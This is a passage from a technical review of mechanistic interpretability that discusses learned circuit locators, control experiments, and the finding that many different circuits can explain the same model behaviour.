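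The theorem guarantees only that such a function exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one, using an invertible neural network as φ. They tested it on Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters, using a variable for the order of the names in the indirect object identification task. On models with random weights, the swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time, although the theorem doesn't cover untrained models because they can't solve the task. The learned φ also fitted the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task, but less accurately.

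The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer φ fitted the model almost perfectly both before and throughout training. A rotation came close to a perfect fit only at the end of training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's.

Flexible maps can also erase differences between locations. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, a rotation fits much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which suggests that the variable is easier to find in the earlier layers. But the flexible φ fits almost equally well in every layer.

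These maps have limits in practice. The learned map for indirect object identification failed when tested on names absent from training, so testing on new entities can expose some false fits. In the small network, one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with the flexible φ, probably because φ was still too small.

### Whether a linear method escapes

HyperDAS makes linear swaps, so the theorem does not apply to it, but linearity does not guarantee that a method finds the concept instead of producing the effect itself. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier studies in which similar methods beat chance on random models. In their own experiments, the rotation was sometimes more accurate than the target model, so it may have learned part of the task.

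HyperDAS is also linear only after it has chosen its tokens and subspace. Its hypernetwork chooses them separately for each pair of prompts, so the full procedure is nonlinear. The theorem assumes the same φ for all inputs, so it doesn't establish what such a procedure can do. Choosing the subspace gives the hypernetwork little freedom, since at most two of the subspace's 128 dimensions can differ between pairs. Choosing the tokens probably gives it more.

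HyperDAS works in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider much safer from the subspace illusion than MLP neurons. They argue that everything the model computes at the last token has to pass through the residual stream there, so no earlier component's signal can bypass the swap. But HyperDAS swaps at earlier tokens. By layer 15, attention heads may have copied the country from the city's name to other tokens, and that copy would bypass the swap. A dormant direction at the second-last token of a name could therefore still explain HyperDAS's behaviour.

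### Controls that could tell the cases apart

One control is to train the second model on a target model with random weights. A high score would mean the second model can produce the effect by itself. A low score would be less informative, because random later layers may not be able to turn any representation into the word "France". Randomising only the component in question, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP, avoids this problem.

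Another control shuffles the labels by giving each city a fixed, randomly chosen wrong country. A swap from "Paris" might then have to produce "Peru". Llama 3 has no such association, so any success has to come from the second model. The gap between the scores on real and shuffled labels indicates how much the target model contributes. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers developed this kind of control for probes and later used it on causal methods.

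Testing the second model on concepts absent from its training rules out memorised answers, but it can't show whether the model finds a concept or produces the effect itself. HyperSteer and HyperTransport both work on new concepts, but their designers chose where they change activations.

The most direct control is a network with a known circuit, because researchers can check the second model's result against it. In an ordinary model, a circuit that researchers have worked out by hand can partly serve the same purpose. Makelov and colleagues used one to check the direction that DAS found in GPT-2's residual stream. They calculated which direction most strongly shifts the name mover heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is good evidence that DAS had found the information those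 heads use.

The table shows how the trained systems have done. A dash means that no result is known.

| System | Untrained target | Shuffled labels | Unseen concepts or tasks | Known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymbioteNet | – | – | – | – |
| HyperDAS | – | – | – | – |
| DiffMask and its version for graphs | – | – | – | Passed on toy tasks |
| GCL | – | – | Passed, but less accurate than EAP | Passed, but less accurate than EAP |
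| MechRL | – | – | Passed on some behaviours, short of the faithfulness target on others | Only against components found by hand |

For GCL, the last two columns come from the same test, on 16 networks with known circuits. Steering is also less of a concern for GCL than for the other systems, because it learns from the correct edges and never changes the target model's activations. It can't produce the behaviour itself, though it can still be wrong about a circuit. MechRL can only remove edges from GPT-2, so it has less room to create an effect than a system that writes new values.

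These controls would be most useful for HyperDAS. Shuffling the labels would be the easiest, since it only requires reassigning the countries in the existing training examples. Holding out a whole attribute, such as a city's time zone, would take only one more training run and also test whether HyperDAS can use a description that was not in its training data.

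## Whether a concept has one location to find

Checking a locator's prediction against a known circuit is only fair if there is one right answer. Suppose two circuits reproduce a behaviour equally well, one made of edges a and b and the other of edges c and d. If the label is the first circuit, a locator that predicts the second scores zero on precision and recall, although its answer is just as good. In training, if half of the labels for similar tasks are the first circuit and half are the second, the locator minimises its loss by giving all four edges a score of 0.5. The top two edges might then be a and c, which don't form a working circuit.

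GCL's target networks had been trained to do the task with the labelled circuit alone, so this problem doesn't explain GCL's errors. It arises with ordinary models, where the labels would have to come from a search that returns one circuit out of possibly many.

### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the circuits and interpretations that could explain networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers tested every circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

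They also started from an algorithm, as DAS does, and looked for the neurons that hold its intermediate values. For two different ways of computing XOR, they found 159 placements of these values that passed every interchange intervention, with several for each algorithm. A perfect score on these interventions therefore doesn't establish which algorithm the network uses or which neurons hold its intermediate values.

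The figure of 85 overstates the variety, because adding a harmless edge to a working circuit counts as a new circuit. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to about 910,000. Training one network on more logic gates at once lowered the number, up to about four gates. A language model is much larger than these networks and learns far more tasks, so the two trends would have opposite effects on its number of interpretations.

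### One copying task, 75 circuits

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in Pythia's training text and added a control condition that mixes the bands. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words, so there is no obvious reason for the circuits to differ. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

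The circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined edges. But two from the same band shared only 38%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search on a new sample.

To test whether the differences between bands matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges specific to one band. They then compared how much this raised accuracy on that band and on the others:

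transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band itself

In the largest model, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The smallest model, which is poor at the task, had the lowest transfer efficiency, 81%. So edges that seem specific to rare words help almost as much with common ones. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

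The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, yet in every model, adding them closes the whole gap between the shared edges and the full circuit. This makes the transfer figures harder to interpret. Either these few edges are enough to close that gap, or the test added all of the band's edges outside the shared set. In the second case, edges that several bands have in common would explain some of the transfer.

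Whether there is a shared core depends on how strictly one defines it. The edges found in all five conditions retain 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The edges found in at least three conditions close at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models.

The researchers conclude that the circuits implement one mechanism. Besides the transfer results, they cite an interchange intervention, which copies the vector at the last token from one prompt to another. Copying between a prompt with rare words and one with common words, in either direction, made the four larger models output the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as copying within a band. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they report the layer where the swap worked best, which was layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By then the vector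 may already contain the answer, so the swap could work even if the model computed the answer differently for rare and common words.

A control experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers on a task where the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, disabling attention heads impaired only the copying, and disabling MLPs impaired only the memorised answers. The same transfer test gave an efficiency of about −6% in these models, so the test can detect two mechanisms when they exist.

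They attribute the variety of circuits to ACDC deleting edges one at a time. When several edges can do the same job, small differences between samples determine which one survives. The evidence doesn't show that the intact model has several independent routes. Overwriting any of the 75 circuits while keeping all other edges lowered accuracy to 0.44% or less, which suggests that the model has no complete backup route. The circuits seem to share some essential parts and differ in parts that can be replaced.

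A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement also found different circuits that transferred broadly. But both tasks are simple, and nobody has repeated the study on larger models.

### Components that stand in for each other

An OR gate shows how replaceable parts affect a search. Suppose a model gives the right answer if component A or component B is active, and both are active on the original prompt. Overwriting either component alone changes nothing, but overwriting both removes the right answer. The same is true of two edges that bring the same name to one attention head.

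When A and B can each produce the behaviour alone, the smallest circuit that can produce it is either A or B, but the smallest set whose removal stops it contains both. A locator trained on one of these definitions would give wrong answers under the other.

JuntaLearner, the method by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, looks for sets of components whose removal has an effect. Suppose removing components A and B together has an effect but removing either alone does not, and C and D do nothing. Scoring the four components separately gives four zeros, but scoring all six pairs can reveal A and B as the only pair with an effect. JuntaLearner starts training with large sets, which are more likely to include both members of such a pair, then shrinks them to separate the components that matter from the rest. On all three models in the study, this worked better than training on single components throughout.

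The backups for GPT-2's name mover heads are inactive on the original prompt, so holding them at their original values exposes the effect of the main heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call a component held fixed in this way a witness. Witnesses don't help with the plain OR gate, because B's original value is active.

Holding all eligible components fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it made the circuits more specific to their task but less faithful, and removing them did less damage. Most of JuntaLearner's advantage seems to come from scoring sets of components.

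The two definitions also give different results in real models. MAttr's training overwrites everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner's overwrites the circuit itself. Across 15 pairs of model and task, MAttr's circuits were more faithful than those from JuntaLearner's default settings in eight pairs, but removing JuntaLearner's circuits did more damage in twelve.

### Changing a fact somewhere else

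In earlier work on editing a model's weights, researchers used a method called causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact, such as the city the Space Needle is in. They add noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" until the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restore the original activations at a few layers. They take the layers that bring the answer back as the fact's location. ROME, a popular editing method, used the average results to choose which layer to edit.

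Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing results indicate which layer to edit, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing result with how well an edit at that layer made the model state a chosen falsehood. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

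Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The result is also relevant to locators because it shows that a fact can be overwritten at almost any layer. This doesn't mean the fact is stored in all of them, since Makelov and colleagues later showed that an edit can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

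Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edits, such as erasing a fact. Tracing helped predict an edit's success only when the editing task closely resembled tracing, and the choice of layer remained a much better predictor. A locator trained to find where edits succeed may therefore learn little about where a fact is stored.

### Reasons to expect a more definite answer

Some of the ambiguity may come from the units researchers search over. Bayat Makou and colleagues study circuits whose edges connect whole attention heads and MLPs, each of which can do many things. They leave open whether circuits made of finer parts would vary as much.

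Cammarata argues that single neurons are suitable units. The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses each one for several concepts. Many arrangements would work almost equally well, so how the network assigns concepts to neurons would be largely arbitrary. In his view, most such neurons instead developed step by step. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

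He also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier behind the best-known examples of mixed neurons, keeping its size and training data but using later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99–100% of those in the new version's last layer are. In smaller versions, neurons responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than to mixtures of unrelated things.

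If this holds for language models, a locator could predict neurons that have a stable meaning, instead of directions that depend on how a second model splits up the activations. But the essay is a self-described working hypothesis, and neurons with clear meanings would not guarantee a single circuit. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits for XOR, even though they could interpret the neurons in them as simple logic gates.

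Requiring a circuit to match the model on more than a sample of inputs can also narrow the choice. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit matches the whole network over a continuous range of inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given one. They connect the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input. A verifier, software that proves limits on a network's outputs, then checks that no input in the range makes the two outputs differ by more than a set amount.

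In tests on small vision networks for four datasets, an ordinary search that deletes one part at a time produced circuits that stayed faithful over the whole range in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. Running the verifier at each deletion raised this to 100% and made the circuits only slightly larger, but on one dataset the search took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

A guarantee rules out circuits that only match on the sampled inputs, but more than one can remain. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, the output is the XOR of six components:

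- v₁ computes x₂
- v₂ and v₃ each compute x₁
- v₄ and v₅ each compute x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ is always 0

The duplicates cancel, so the network's output is x₂. Component v₁ alone produces this output for every input, and so do v₂ and v₄ together, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂. These two circuits share no components, and each needs all of its components. Replacing v₂ with v₃, v₄ with v₅, or both gives three more circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit selects v₁ here, but it wouldn't decide between A and B in the OR gate.

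Verification could still help a trained locator. Most of those 50 minutes go into testing deletions one at a time. Checking a predicted circuit takes only one query and doesn't require a label, so a correct circuit would pass even if it differed from the labeled one. For now, this verification works only on networks far smaller than current language models.

### What a locator could predict instead

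The simplest change is to train on a shared core. For each training task, the researcher would run the search several times and label the edges that appear in most of the results. In the copying experiment, the edges found in three of five conditions were nearly enough for full accuracy, but requiring all five left out too much. Majority voting can fail when three or more edges are interchangeable. If each of five searches keeps one of three such edges, the counts may be 2, 2 and 1, so the core includes none of them. Repeating the search also makes labeling take more compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their 75 circuits, or roughly 10 per circuit.

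A locator could instead predict the probability that a search would keep each edge. This needs no new kind of training, since a locator trained on the results of repeated searches will tend to predict how often each edge was kept. An edge with a probability near 1 probably belongs to the core, and one near 0.5 may be replaceable. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest a related approach, Bayesian circuit discovery, as future work.

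Separate probabilities don't show which edges belong together. In the example, edges a to d each have a probability of 0.5. If the researcher decides whether to include each edge with an independent coin flip, the result contains a complete circuit only 7 times in 16. The locator should therefore choose edges one at a time and update the other probabilities after each choice. Once it has chosen a, the probability of b should rise towards 1 and those of c and d should fall towards 0. MechRL already does something similar when it rescores the remaining edges after choosing each edge to cut.

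Running such a locator several times would give several alternative circuits. If real models have nearly as many alternatives as Méloux and colleagues found, listing them all is impractical, but testing a few is enough. The researcher can keep each predicted circuit in turn and overwrite everything else to see whether it produces the behaviour alone. Overwriting only the edges unique to one circuit, and then the edges unique to each circuit all at once, would show whether the target model can switch between routes or whether the search returned different parts of the same route.
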